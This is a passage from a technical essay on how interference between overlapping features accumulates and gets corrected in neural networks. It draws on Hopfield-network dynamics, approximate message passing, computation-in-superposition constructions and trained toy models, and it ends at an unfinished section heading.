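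An error of that size does little harm to a signal of 1, but a network has many layers. Suppose that each layer adds an error of typical size 0.05 to the same feature. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and ten layers give $0.05\sqrt{10} \approx 0.16$. If all ten errors are the same, they give 0.5. If any two layers' errors have correlation $\rho$, the total after $L$ layers is

$$0.05\sqrt{L + L(L-1)\rho}.$$

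| Correlation between two layers' errors | Total after 10 layers | Total after 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Halves with each layer of separation | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 at any separation | 0.22 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.80 |

If the correlation halves with each layer of separation, the total is at most about 1.7 times what it would be without correlation, however many layers there are. A correlation that fades more slowly can make the total larger. A correlation that doesn't fade, even one as small as 0.1, eventually makes the total grow in proportion to the number of layers.

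Errors can repeat if the same features stay active, their directions persist in the residual stream, and successive layers read along the same directions. The overlap is then the same at each layer, including its sign. If each layer instead reads along new, unrelated directions, the signs vary and the errors partly cancel.

Interference that repeats across layers does not require memory if it comes from a resolved feature, because an observer can compute it from the feature's present strength. If the description omits a feature that persists across layers, earlier errors help predict later ones. Earlier errors don't help only when different omitted features interfere at each layer and are unrelated to the earlier ones.

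The past can also matter in two ways, through memory weights or through noise that is correlated over time. In the earlier two-variable example, $x$ affected $y$ with weight −0.1 and $y$ acted back on $x$, which produced the memory weights. If we set the −0.1 to zero, the memory weights vanish, but the noise $0.2d^{\,t}y_0$ is still correlated from one step to the next. Models of associative memory show both effects, and in some of them one occurs without the other.

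### Recall in a Hopfield network

John Hopfield proposed the best-known of these models in 1982. It has $N$ neurons, each in state $S_i = +1$ or $-1$, and stores $\alpha N$ random patterns $\xi^\mu$, whose entries are also $+1$ or $-1$. The connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ has weight $\frac1N\sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu$. At each step, every neuron adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total as its new state. Given a damaged copy of a stored pattern, the network should restore the original.

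The natural resolved variable is the overlap with the pattern to be recalled, $q = \frac1N\sum_i \xi_i^1S_i$, which is 1 for perfect recall and near 0 for an unrelated state. Neuron $i$ receives

$$u_i = \underbrace{\xi_i^1\,q}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\mu\ge2}\xi_i^\mu\,q^\mu}_{\text{cross-talk}},$$

where $q^\mu$ is the overlap with pattern $\mu$. The model can recall only when it holds fewer patterns than neurons, so this is not superposition in the strict sense. But random patterns overlap anyway, and the cross-talk arises in the same way.

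At first, each unwanted overlap $q^\mu$ has variance $1/N$, so the total cross-talk from $\alpha N$ patterns has variance $\alpha$, as *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) derives. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its standard deviation is 0.32. If the network starts exactly at the stored pattern, Gaussian noise with this spread pushes fewer than one neuron in a thousand to the wrong sign.

The simplest closure assumes that the cross-talk keeps this variance forever. The fraction of correct neurons minus the fraction of wrong ones is then

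$$q_{t+1} = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{q_t}{\sqrt{2\alpha}}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable lies between $-x$ and $x$. For small $q$ the right-hand side is about $q\sqrt{2/(\pi\alpha)}$, so the overlap grows from small values if $\alpha$ is below $2/\pi \approx 0.637$. This would be the storage capacity, the largest $\alpha$ at which recall works. According to Coolen (2000), in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks II. Dynamics*, both simulations and equilibrium theory put the true capacity near 0.139 (other authors often quote 0.138). The simple closure is wrong by a factor of more than four.

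### Why the cross-talk grows

Cross-talk correlates the state with the other patterns, so treating the state as unrelated to them is a mistake. Suppose cross-talk from pattern 2 tips some neurons towards that pattern's values. The new state then overlaps more with pattern 2 than a random state would, so pattern 2 contributes more cross-talk at the next step.

Shun-ichi Amari and Kenjiro Maginu built this effect into a closure in 1988. They still assumed that the cross-talk follows a bell curve, with independent values at different times, but let its variance $s_t^2$ change. In the form that Coolen gives, and without random errors in the neurons' updates, the equations are

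$$q_{t+1} = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{q_t}{\sqrt2\,s_t}\right), \qquad s_{t+1}^2 = \alpha + 2\alpha\,q_{t+1}q_t\,\chi_t + \chi_t^2s_t^2, \qquad \chi_t = \sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{e^{-q_t^2/2s_t^2}}{s_t}.$$

The susceptibility $\chi_t$ measures the neurons' average response to a small change in their input. The last term in the variance is old cross-talk that the neurons pass on, and the middle term comes from the correlation between old and fresh cross-talk. Starting with $s_0^2 = \alpha = 0.1$ gives the following results for two initial overlaps.

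| Step | Overlap, starting at 0.5 | Cross-talk variance | Overlap, starting at 0.2 | Cross-talk variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The first run recovers the pattern. In the second run, the overlap more than doubles in one step but then slowly declines towards zero, because the variance has grown almost sixfold. The simple closure predicts full recovery in both runs.

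The second run also shows directly that the overlap is not a closed description. If the network starts at an overlap of 0.47 with randomly placed errors, the next overlap is 0.86, but if it reaches 0.47 by its own updates from 0.2, the next overlap is still 0.47. Adding $s_t$ as a second variable distinguishes the two cases.

Amari and Maginu's equations work well when recall succeeds. They give a capacity of about 0.160, which is much closer to the true value but still too high. *Analysis of Bidirectional Associative Memory using SCSNA and Statistical Neurodynamics* reports that they also overestimate how badly damaged a starting pattern can be and still be recalled.

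The remaining error comes largely from assuming that cross-talk at different times is independent. *A hierarchy of macrodynamical equations for associative memory* (Masato Okada, 1995) includes correlations between time steps. His first-order equations are Amari and Maginu's, and the higher-order ones reproduce the equilibrium capacity. Coolen notes that even these equations fail at intermediate times, because the cross-talk follows a bell curve only approximately, and only when recall succeeds.

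Correlations in the cross-talk increase its variance in the settled state. Each step returns a fraction $\chi$ of the cross-talk. With fixed patterns, every return has the same sign as the original, so the amplitudes add up to $1 + \chi + \chi^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\chi)$ and the variance becomes $\alpha/(1-\chi)^2$. If the returns had unrelated signs, only their variances would add, giving $\alpha/(1-\chi^2)$. Repeated and independent errors over ten layers differ in the same way. At the capacity limit, $\chi$ is about 0.18, so the variance is $1.49\alpha$ instead of $1.03\alpha$. Putting the larger variance into the equation for the overlap gives the equilibrium capacity of 0.138.

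### When a neuron's past returns to it

The only fully exact method that Coolen describes is generating functional analysis, which works with the probabilities of whole histories of the network and averages them over all possible sets of patterns. In a very large network, the problem reduces to a single typical neuron $\sigma$. With signs chosen so that +1 means agreement with the recalled pattern, its input is

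$$u(t) = q(t) + \alpha\sum_{t'<t}R(t,t')\,\sigma(t') + \sqrt\alpha\,\phi(t).$$

The three terms resemble those of the generalised Langevin equation. The first depends on the present overlap. The second, which physicists call the retarded self-interaction, depends on the neuron's own past states. The third, $\phi$, is Gaussian noise correlated in time.

The memory in the interference comes from each neuron's influence returning to it through the rest of the network. Neuron $i$, in state $S_i$, contributes $\xi_i^\mu S_i/N$ to the overlap with pattern $\mu$. The other neurons respond, and the overlap at the next step contains $\chi\,\xi_i^\mu S_i/N$. When this overlap acts back on neuron $i$, it picks up another factor $\xi_i^\mu$. Since $(\xi_i^\mu)^2 = 1$, every pattern returns a contribution of the same sign, $\chi S_i/N$. The $\alpha N$ contributions add up to $\alpha\chi S_i$, which does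 not vanish as the network grows.

A small change to the connections removes this term. If the weights are $\frac1N\sum_\mu\xi_i^{\mu+1}\xi_j^\mu$, the network moves from each pattern to the next and so recalls a sequence. The influence that returns to neuron $i$ now contains products of entries from different patterns. These products are positive as often as negative, so their sum shrinks to zero as the network grows. Düring, Coolen and Sherrington report in *Phase Diagram and Storage Capacity of Sequence Processing Neural Networks* that the capacity rises to 0.269 as a result.

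Randomly removing most of the connections can have a similar effect. If each connection is one-way and each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, almost no path leads back to the neuron where it began. The cross-talk variance then stays at $\alpha$, and the simple closure that failed for Hopfield's network is exact. But if the sparse connections all run both ways, each one provides a return path and the self-interaction remains.

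| Network | Self-interaction | Settled cross-talk variance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full connections, fixed patterns | Yes | $\alpha/(1-\chi)^2$ | 0.139 |
| Full connections, sequence of patterns | No | $\alpha/(1-\chi^2)$ | 0.269 |
| Sparse one-way connections, fixed patterns | No | $\alpha$ | 0.637 |

In the sparse network, $\alpha$ is the number of patterns per incoming connection instead of per neuron.

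For the sequence network, *Transient dynamics for sequence processing neural networks* confirms that equations based on Gaussian cross-talk are exact. The cross-talk can be correlated in time even though the self-interaction is zero, so the absence of a memory term doesn't prove that the noise is white. This doesn't contradict the fluctuation-dissipation relation, which applies to stationary systems under Mori's projection.

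Finding closed equations for Hopfield's original network is much harder. Coolen concludes that an exact theory seems to need a number of variables that grows as the square of the number of steps, because it must include how the states at every pair of times are related. Some approximate closures use fewer variables. One tracks the overlap, the width of the cross-talk and a shift in its average that depends on the neuron's current state, and it agrees well but not perfectly with simulations. Another tracks only the overlap and the total strength of the unwanted overlaps, and assumes that all states with the same two values are equally likely. It is exact at short times and in equilibrium, but not in between.

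### More patterns than neurons

Newer versions of the model can store far more patterns than they have neurons, which brings them closer to superposition. In a dense associative memory, neuron $i$ receives the input $n\sum_\mu\xi_i^\mu(q^\mu)^{n-1}$, where $q^\mu$ is the network state's overlap with pattern $\mu$. Raising the overlaps to a power suppresses the small ones, and the number of patterns that a network of $N$ neurons can store grows as $N^{n-1}$.

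Mimura, Sumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory*, found that this changes the noise but not the need for memory. For $n \ge 3$ the cross-talk variance no longer grows with the overlap, so the network should less often begin to recall a pattern and then lose it. The retarded self-interaction remains, however. Mimura and colleagues neglected it to obtain a simple equation,

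$$q_{t+1} = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{q_t^{\,n-1}}{\sqrt{2\alpha'}}\right),$$

where $\alpha'$ is the number of patterns divided by $N^{n-1}$ and multiplied by $1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2n-3)$.

*Sequential Retrieval in Dense Associative Memory* (Mishima, Sakata and Mimura, 2026) showed that the same equation is exact if the network recalls a sequence instead. The noise may still be correlated in time, but only its variance at the present step affects the next overlap. For pairwise connections ($n = 2$), the current overlap alone doesn't determine the next one even in sequence recall, because the variance changes from step to step.

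For $n = 3$ the capacity is $\alpha' = 0.252$, or about 21,000 patterns in a network of 500 neurons (42 per neuron). Mishima and colleagues simulated networks of this size, and their results agreed well with the theory on which starting overlaps lead to recall. The simulated overlaps differed from the theory in some runs, mostly those with intermediate starting overlaps, probably because the theory assumes an infinitely large network.

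These results show that interference can be memoryless even when patterns far outnumber neurons. But the network recalls only one pattern at a time, whereas a layer in superposition holds many active features at once.

### Removing the memory on purpose

Approximate message passing is an algorithm for recovering many active features at once. David Donoho, Arian Maleki and Andrea Montanari introduced it in 2009 for compressed sensing, the problem of finding a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. For features, this means recovering the sparse strengths $f$ from $h = Wf$, where $h$ has $m$ dimensions and $f$ has $d$ entries.

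One method is to read out every feature, set small readings to zero, subtract the contribution of the remaining ones from $h$, and repeat. The first readout is $W^Th$, which equals $f$ plus cross-talk of typical size $\sqrt{k/m}$ for $k$ active features at strength 1. The calculation becomes difficult at the second step because the estimate $\hat f$ already depends on the overlaps in $W$. Reading out the error through the same overlaps produces cross-talk correlated with the estimate, as in Hopfield's network.

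Approximate message passing adds one term to cancel this correlation:

$$r_t = h - W\hat f_t + \underbrace{\frac{n_t}{m}\,r_{t-1}}_{\text{Onsager correction}}, \qquad \hat f_{t+1} = \eta\!\left(\hat f_t + W^Tr_t\right).$$

Here $r_t$ is the corrected residual and $n_t$ is the number of nonzero entries in $\hat f_t$. The function $\eta$ moves every value towards zero by a fixed threshold and sets any value whose magnitude is below the threshold to zero. The correction is named after the chemist Lars Onsager, who studied how a molecule's surroundings act back on it.

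The coefficient $n_t/m$ follows from the same reasoning as the self-interaction. Entry $a$ of the previous residual enters the reading of feature $j$ with weight $W_{aj}$. If feature $j$ passes the threshold, $W\hat f_t$ returns this contribution to entry $a$, multiplied by $W_{aj}$ again. Since $W_{aj}^2$ is always positive and averages $1/m$, $n_t$ such features return $n_t/m$ times the old residual. Subtracting $W\hat f_t$ removes this amount from the new residual, and the correction adds it back.

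After the correction, the errors in $\hat f_t + W^Tr_t$ behave like fresh bell-curve noise of some size $\tau_t$, and a single equation predicts how this size changes:

$$\tau_{t+1}^2 = \frac dm\,E\!\left[\big(\eta(F + \tau_tZ) - F\big)^2\right], \qquad \tau_0^2 = \frac dm\,E[F^2],$$

where $F$ is the strength of a randomly chosen feature and $Z$ is a standard bell-curve variable. This equation is called state evolution. It is a closed, memoryless description of the error.

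Suppose $m = 4{,}096$, $d = 40{,}960$, 50 features are active at strength 1, and the threshold is three times the current noise. The noise starts at 0.11, as for a single readout, and falls to 0.039, 0.014 and 0.005 over the next three steps. About 160 features pass the first threshold, including false alarms, so the correction's coefficient is only 0.04. The correction matters more when the number of active features is close to the limit of what any method of this kind can recover. Donoho and colleagues found that, near this limit, the algorithm succeeded on problems where plain thresholding failed.

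The guarantee depends heavily on $W$. Mohsen Bayati and Montanari proved state evolution in 2011 for matrices with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and variance $1/m$, in the limit where $m$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio. Their proof assumes a fixed number of steps, a smooth enough $\eta$, and features independent of the matrix. Later work extended the result to other independent entries. If the entries have a nonzero average or strong correlations, the basic algorithm can diverge, and versions of it for some structured matrices need corrections from all earlier steps.

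The directions in trained networks don't obviously meet these conditions. Even in the toy models, five features in a plane form a regular pentagon. To correct interference in this way, a layer would also need access to the previous residual, not only the present estimate.

### Features of different ages

Interference can also occur between features that entered a network at different times. Shi and colleagues describe work by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on recurrent networks that must output each input after a delay of $\tau$ steps. The hidden state has to keep each input until then, so with $d$ features it holds $d(\tau+1)$ combinations of feature and age in the same few dimensions.

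In a linear recurrent network, the same matrix acts on the state at every step. For a single feature, an input of age $s$ therefore lies along $w^{(s)}$, the input direction after $s$ applications of the matrix. A readout along $v$ gives

$$v\cdot h_t = \sum_s\left(v\cdot w^{(s)}\right)f_{t-s}.$$

The overlaps $v\cdot w^{(s)}$ set how much each earlier input contributes to the present reading, so the interference here is literally a memory kernel. An observer who has recorded the inputs can calculate it exactly. Without that record, it looks like noise that is correlated in time, because each input disturbs several readings in a row.

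Sharma and colleagues split the expected error into several parts. Projection interference comes from a single input of the wrong age and is proportional to the probability $p$ that an input is active. Composition interference comes from pairs of inputs of different ages and is proportional to $p^2$, so it matters less when inputs are rare. If a ReLU follows the readout, an input adds no error while it is held along a direction that gives a negative reading, at least when it is the only active input.

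Suppose the recurrent matrix rotates a two-dimensional state by 120 degrees and halves its length at each step, and the network must output the input it received two steps earlier. If the readout is scaled so that this input gives 1, inputs of the same strength from 0 to 5 steps earlier give −2, −1, 1, −¼, −⅛ and ⅛. When only one input is active, the ReLU removes every wrong reading except the final ⅛. But if the inputs from 0 and 2 steps earlier are both active at strength 1, their readings sum to −1, and the ReLU outputs 0 instead of 1.

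Trained linear networks approximated this kind of spiral. When several features competed for two dimensions, the networks tended to either keep a feature at every required age or drop it entirely. They kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays. These are selected solutions, since only 8% to 54% of the trained models showed these geometries.

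An older line of work avoids such patterns by using random recurrent weights. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) explains that feedback normally creates complicated statistical dependencies, which make recurrent networks hard to analyse. Randomising the weights makes some of these networks tractable, and Gaussian statistics then predict retrieval accuracy. The overlap between items stored at different times can therefore be structured or noise-like, depending on the weights.

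Memory kernels appear in mean-field theories of training, which describe one typical weight under the average influence of all the others. In 2020, Francesca Mignacco and colleagues derived such a theory for a simple classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent, and its equation for the typical weight contains a memory kernel and correlated noise. The memory arises because training reuses examples. An update changes the network's error on an example, and that error affects the weights when the example comes up again. If every update uses a new example, this feedback disappears. David Saad and Sara Solla showed in 1995 that some large networks trained this way obey closed equations in the current values of a few overlaps. These kernels describe how weights change during training, so they don't imply that interference carries memory from layer to layer in the trained network.

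### What makes interference memoryless

In all of these models, memory requires influence to pass from a resolved variable through the unresolved ones and back. Each path usually contributes very little, so the total is large only if many contributions have the same sign, as they do when the influence returns through the same overlaps by which it left.

The argument also applies to features in superposition, though no source appears to make this step. Suppose feature A increases by a small amount $\delta$, and $n$ omitted features respond through their overlaps with A and write the result back along their own directions. If the next layer reads A along its old direction, each omitted feature contributes its squared overlap times $\delta$, for a total of about $n\delta/m$ in $m$ dimensions. With 160 omitted features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 4% of the original change. If the next layer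 uses new and unrelated directions, the contributions have random signs and add up to only about $\sqrt n\,\delta/m$, or 0.3%.

A transformer could fall anywhere between these cases. Each layer has its own weights, which favours interference with random signs. For example, in a stack of layers that store independently drawn patterns, no neuron receives its own past state, and the cross-talk variance follows the rule for the sequence network. But a transformer's layers share a residual stream, and if they also share feature directions, the same overlaps can act repeatedly.

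Even without return paths, errors can be correlated from layer to layer if the same omitted features stay active. Interference is therefore fully memoryless only if the omitted features, or the signs of their overlaps, also change quickly from one layer to the next. Many small contributions make the cross-talk roughly Gaussian at any one layer, but they don't guarantee that it is memoryless. Hopfield's network has them too, and its cross-talk still depends on the past.

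## How do networks keep interference from spoiling their computation?

A layer can tolerate some interference if its neurons don't respond to small inputs. A ReLU with a negative bias works this way, because it outputs zero until its input exceeds a threshold. Shi and colleagues describe the toy models of superposition as using negative biases for this purpose. A threshold can't remove every error, and theorists have designed networks that do more to limit interference. It is less clear whether trained networks use similar methods.

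### Thresholds and their price

Suppose that the cross-talk in an inactive feature's readout follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. A ReLU without a bias passes on 0.4$s$ on average. With a threshold $b$, the average becomes

$$E[\mathrm{ReLU}(X-b)] = s\,\phi\!\left(\frac bs\right) - b\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac bs\right).$$

At $b = 2s$ this is $0.0540s - 0.0455s = 0.0085s$, which is 47 times smaller. The table applies the formula to the earlier layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, 20 of them active, where $s$ is about 0.13.

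| Threshold | Average leak per inactive feature | Total leak from all inactive features | Average output of a feature at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4$s$ | 530 | 1 |
| $s$ | 0.083$s$ | 110 | 0.87 |
| 2$s$ | 0.0085$s$ | 11 | 0.73 |
| 3$s$ | 0.0004$s$ | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The threshold weakens the signal. A later layer can multiply the outputs to restore their strength, but this also multiplies the leak. A feature whose strength is well below the threshold usually disappears.

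The best threshold also depends on how many features the input activates. If 80 are active instead of 20, $s$ doubles, and a threshold fixed at 0.27 is only one standard deviation above zero. The leak from each inactive feature then rises about twentyfold.

Thresholding does nothing about errors in the active features. If cross-talk raises a reading from 1 to 1.1, the output is also 0.1 too high. Rounding can remove this error when features are Boolean, meaning that each is either 0 or 1. The function

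$$3\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac23)\big]$$

gives 0 for any reading below ⅓ and 1 for any reading above ⅔. No such function exists for a feature that can take any strength, because a reading of 0.9 could be a correct 0.9 or a damaged 1.

Both methods, as described so far, need at least one ReLU per feature, so 10,000 features would need at least 10,000 neurons. Computation in superposition is the harder task of computing more functions than a layer has neurons.

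### Many ANDs from few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version of this task. The input consists of $d$ Boolean features, of which at most $k$ are active, and the layer must compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute one AND, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is 1 only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1. But with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

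Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron responds only when at least two features in its subset are active. One reads the AND of features A and B by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.05. A typical pair of features then shares 25 neurons. If A and B are the only active features, all 25 output 1 and the reading is exactly 1. If A, C and D are active but B is not, each of the 25 neurons should output 0, but about a tenth of them also connect to C or D and wrongly activate. The reading is then about 0.1, which a later threshold can easily distinguish from 1. So 10,000 neurons can compute most of what half a million could, as long as few features are active.

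Hänni and colleagues also showed that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. The readout adds the activations of neurons on which A and B have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. Reading "A and B" from a network's activations with a probe is therefore weak evidence that training produced the AND or that later layers use it.

### Resetting the error at each step

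A deep network needs many such layers, and errors passed from one to the next can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by inserting a correction layer after each computing layer. The correction layer gives every feature a code, a random set of neurons with random signs. It reads each feature, adds the reading to the neurons in that feature's code, and rounds every neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding function uses eight ReLUs and removes any error smaller than ⅓.

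For example, a network might have 1,000,000 rounding neurons and 5,000,000 features, four of them active. Each feature's code contains about 500 neurons, and each neuron belongs to about 2,500 codes. If every feature's reading is wrong by 0.002, the errors reach a neuron with random signs and add up to about $0.002\sqrt{2500} = 0.1$, which the rounding removes at nearly every neuron.

The layer's output is now almost exactly the sum of the four active codes. Some interference remains because codes overlap. An inactive feature shares on average one of its 500 neurons with the active features, so its reading is typically wrong by 1/500, or 0.002 again. If the old error was small enough to round away, it barely affects the final error, which depends on the new codes.

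The same reasoning limits the number of features, $d$. In a layer with $m$ neurons, reading errors of size $\varepsilon$ add up at each neuron to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/\sqrt{km}}$, which must stay well below ⅓. The layer leaves an error of about $\sqrt{k/m}$. For the next correction layer to tolerate this error, $d$ can be at most a constant times $m^{3/2}/\sqrt k$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise links the $m^{3/2}$ scale to the error that the correction layer can tolerate.

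Hänni and colleagues alternate the two kinds of layer to build a network that can emulate a Boolean circuit of $L$ steps in $2L$ layers. Its width grows as $d^{2/3}k^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The construction requires that at most $k$ features be active at each intermediate step, and the network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

Such a network would have a nearly closed feature-level description. The Boolean features at one step determine those at the next, and the remaining errors are too small to affect the result, so knowing earlier features would not improve the prediction. This link to closure is an inference. Approximate message passing, from the last section, had to store its previous residual to remove correlated errors. A correction layer uses only the current vector, but it relies on each feature having just two possible values.

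### Exact recovery and a lower bound

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a construction that recovers the Boolean state exactly. It also gives each feature a random code, this time of zeros and ones, and represents the active features by the sum of their codes. Averaging this sum over the neurons in one feature's code gives at least 1 if the feature is active and a small number if it isn't, so a threshold at ½ identifies every active feature.

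Applying that threshold to each feature separately would again take $d$ neurons. Adler and Shavit avoid this by multiplying the decoding and re-encoding matrices in advance to get a single $m \times m$ matrix. With about $\sqrt d\,\log d$ neurons, the noise at each neuron stays below ¼, and a few layers of biases and ReLUs remove it. The output is again an exact sum of codes, so the network can repeat these steps any number of times without accumulating error.

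The construction gives both inputs of an AND the same code, called an output channel. The neurons in the channel add the two inputs and subtract 1. This works well if each input feeds only a few ANDs. An input that feeds more than about $d^{1/4}$ ANDs (where $d$ now counts the outputs) would cause too much overlap, so it gets a reusable code of its own.

Adler and Shavit also proved that no method can do much better. If changing a network's weights lets it perform any task in a family, the weights must hold enough bits to specify the task. There are $d!$ ways to reorder $d$ features, so specifying one takes at least $\log_2(d!)$ bits. For a million features this is 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million eight-bit weights, which would fill a square matrix about 1,520 neurons wide.

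In general, the lower bound is about $\sqrt{d\log d}$ neurons, and it holds even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. A layer of $m$ neurons can therefore compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features of this kind, although it can store exponentially many. The bound applies to networks that can perform every task in the family, so a single task with a convenient structure may need fewer neurons.

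### How far the proofs go

| Result | Neurons needed, ignoring logarithms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs of $d$ separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | Independent of $d$ | Sketch in the main text, fuller argument in the appendix |
| Deep circuits with correction layers (Hänni and colleagues) | $d^{2/3}k^2$ | Sketch, with a partly drafted appendix |
| Exact reordering and ANDs with $d$ outputs (Adler and Shavit) | $\sqrt d$ | Proof for a fixed number of active features |
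| Lower bound for these tasks (Adler and Shavit) | $\sqrt d$ | Proof |

Parts of the appendix to Hänni and colleagues' paper are notes and unfinished sentences, and Shi and colleagues describe its argument for deep circuits as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The paper also gives two different widths for computing all pairwise ANDs of inputs in superposition, $d^{2/3}$ in the abstract and $\sqrt d$ in the theorem.

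At least one sketch contains a mistake. Its example uses points $(x, y)$ in a square, with one feature present when $x > 0$ and another when $y > 0$. A ReLU layer can make their AND linearly separable, contrary to the sketch's claim. Three ReLUs are enough to compute $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$, which is the smaller of $x$ and $y$ and so is positive exactly when both features are present. The main constructions don't depend on this example.

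All these results are asymptotic. They describe how width grows for very large $d$, and we can infer little from them about networks of a given size. In the correction-layer example, a layer of 10,000 neurons with the same safety margin could reset only about 5,000 features, so it would not be in superposition. The sketch for pairwise ANDs uses about $(\log d)^8/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. If the hidden constant is 1 and the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, this improves on one neuron per pair only above roughly 400,000 features.

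Both constructions also become very large when many features are active. The largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary has 30 million features, about a hundred of them active at a time. For these values, $d^{2/3}k^2$ is about a billion neurons, more than one neuron per feature would require. The size of Adler and Shavit's construction includes the factor $2^k$, which is about $10^{30}$ for a hundred active features. Better constructions may exist, but these two don't explain how a large language model could compute in superposition.

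### Do trained networks learn shared codes?

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a small trained network that seemed to compute in superposition. It received 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1 and had to compute the ReLU of each with only 50 neurons. The obvious solution, computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest, gives an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature, while the trained network had an error of about 0.06.

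Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to another part of the task. The network wrote the 100 features along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream and read them back along the same directions. The directions overlapped slightly, so each output contained some cross-talk from other features. The 50 neurons were therefore fitting

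$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ cancels the cross-talk. Correcting a linear error is a different task from computing 100 ReLUs, and 50 neurons can do part of it by covering the 50 most important directions of $M$.

The experiments supported this explanation. The advantage grew with the size of $M$, up to a point, and disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed $M$. It also disappeared when they moved a trained network to the task without $M$ and continued training, which makes it unlikely that $M$ had merely helped the network find a better solution. But they could not fully explain the trained weights. A solution they built from $M$ alone had a similar pattern of errors but did not perform as well as the trained network.

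The next step was to change the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much loss as 25 errors of 0.2. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as 625 of them, so training much more strongly favours many small errors over a few large ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained the network without $M$ under both losses. With squared error, the network computed half of the 100 features and ignored the others, while with the fourth power it computed all of them about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also produced shared solutions.

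The shared solution was a code like those in the theory. Each feature's code is the five to seven neurons it strongly activates, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. The output weights nearly invert the input weights. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another feature's code, the second feature always had the largest output. Replacing all the weights with a simplified version that used the same codes and just three adjustable numbers raised the loss by only 13%. Ignoring half of the features gave a loss 28 times that of the trained network.

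Sharing neurons between features weakens the network's outputs, as a threshold would. The outputs are on average about 0.81 times the correct values. An active feature leaks into the outputs of many inactive ones through the shared neurons, and shrinking all the outputs reduces this leak.

This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in one small layer with a suitable loss. Networks trained to compute pairwise ANDs are a second example, because researchers found Adler and Shavit's output channels in them. Neither case includes a correction layer, and language models minimise a different loss from the ones tested here.

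For language models, the evidence is indirect. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) added small vectors to the residual stream and measured how much the output changed. Very small vectors had little effect, as one would expect if later layers remove small errors. The models were more sensitive to vectors along a single candidate feature than to vectors along a mixture of two.

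Thresholds would produce this pattern. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and each has a threshold of 0.8. An addition of length 1 along one direction crosses that feature's threshold, but an equal mixture of the same length moves only 0.71 along each direction and has no effect. The result is consistent with error correction for individual features. But the candidate directions came from contrasting pairs of prompts, so they may not be the features the models use. The test also does not identify which neurons would make the corrections.

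### Interference in the weights

Overlapping directions also affect the connections between features. A virtual weight is the effective connection between two features, computed by multiplying the matrices on the path between them. If both features share a narrow residual stream with many others, this product will usually be nonzero even when the connection does nothing useful.

Olah and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy model that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and must return each one unchanged. The model has 2,000 stored weights but 10,000 virtual weights between features. Only the 100 that link a feature to itself are useful, and the other 9,900 come from overlaps between features.

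An interference weight can be defined in two ways. The first definition compares the observed weights with the ideal weights of a larger network without superposition, and treats the difference as interference. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

The definitions can disagree. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8. Under the first definition, the observed weight consists of a real part of 1 and an interference part of −0.2. Under the second, the whole weight is real, because removing it makes the model worse. The second definition is easier to apply to a trained network because the network's ideal weights are unknown.

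When the researchers trained the toy model twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Most interference weights in this model are also smaller than the useful ones, so removing weights below a certain size would remove much of the interference.

In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of ideal connections, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone no longer separated them. Measures of how much a weight contributes on typical inputs may work better, and the researchers compared several that take little compute. They asked readers to treat all of these results as preliminary and to have low confidence in them.

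### A one-layer language model

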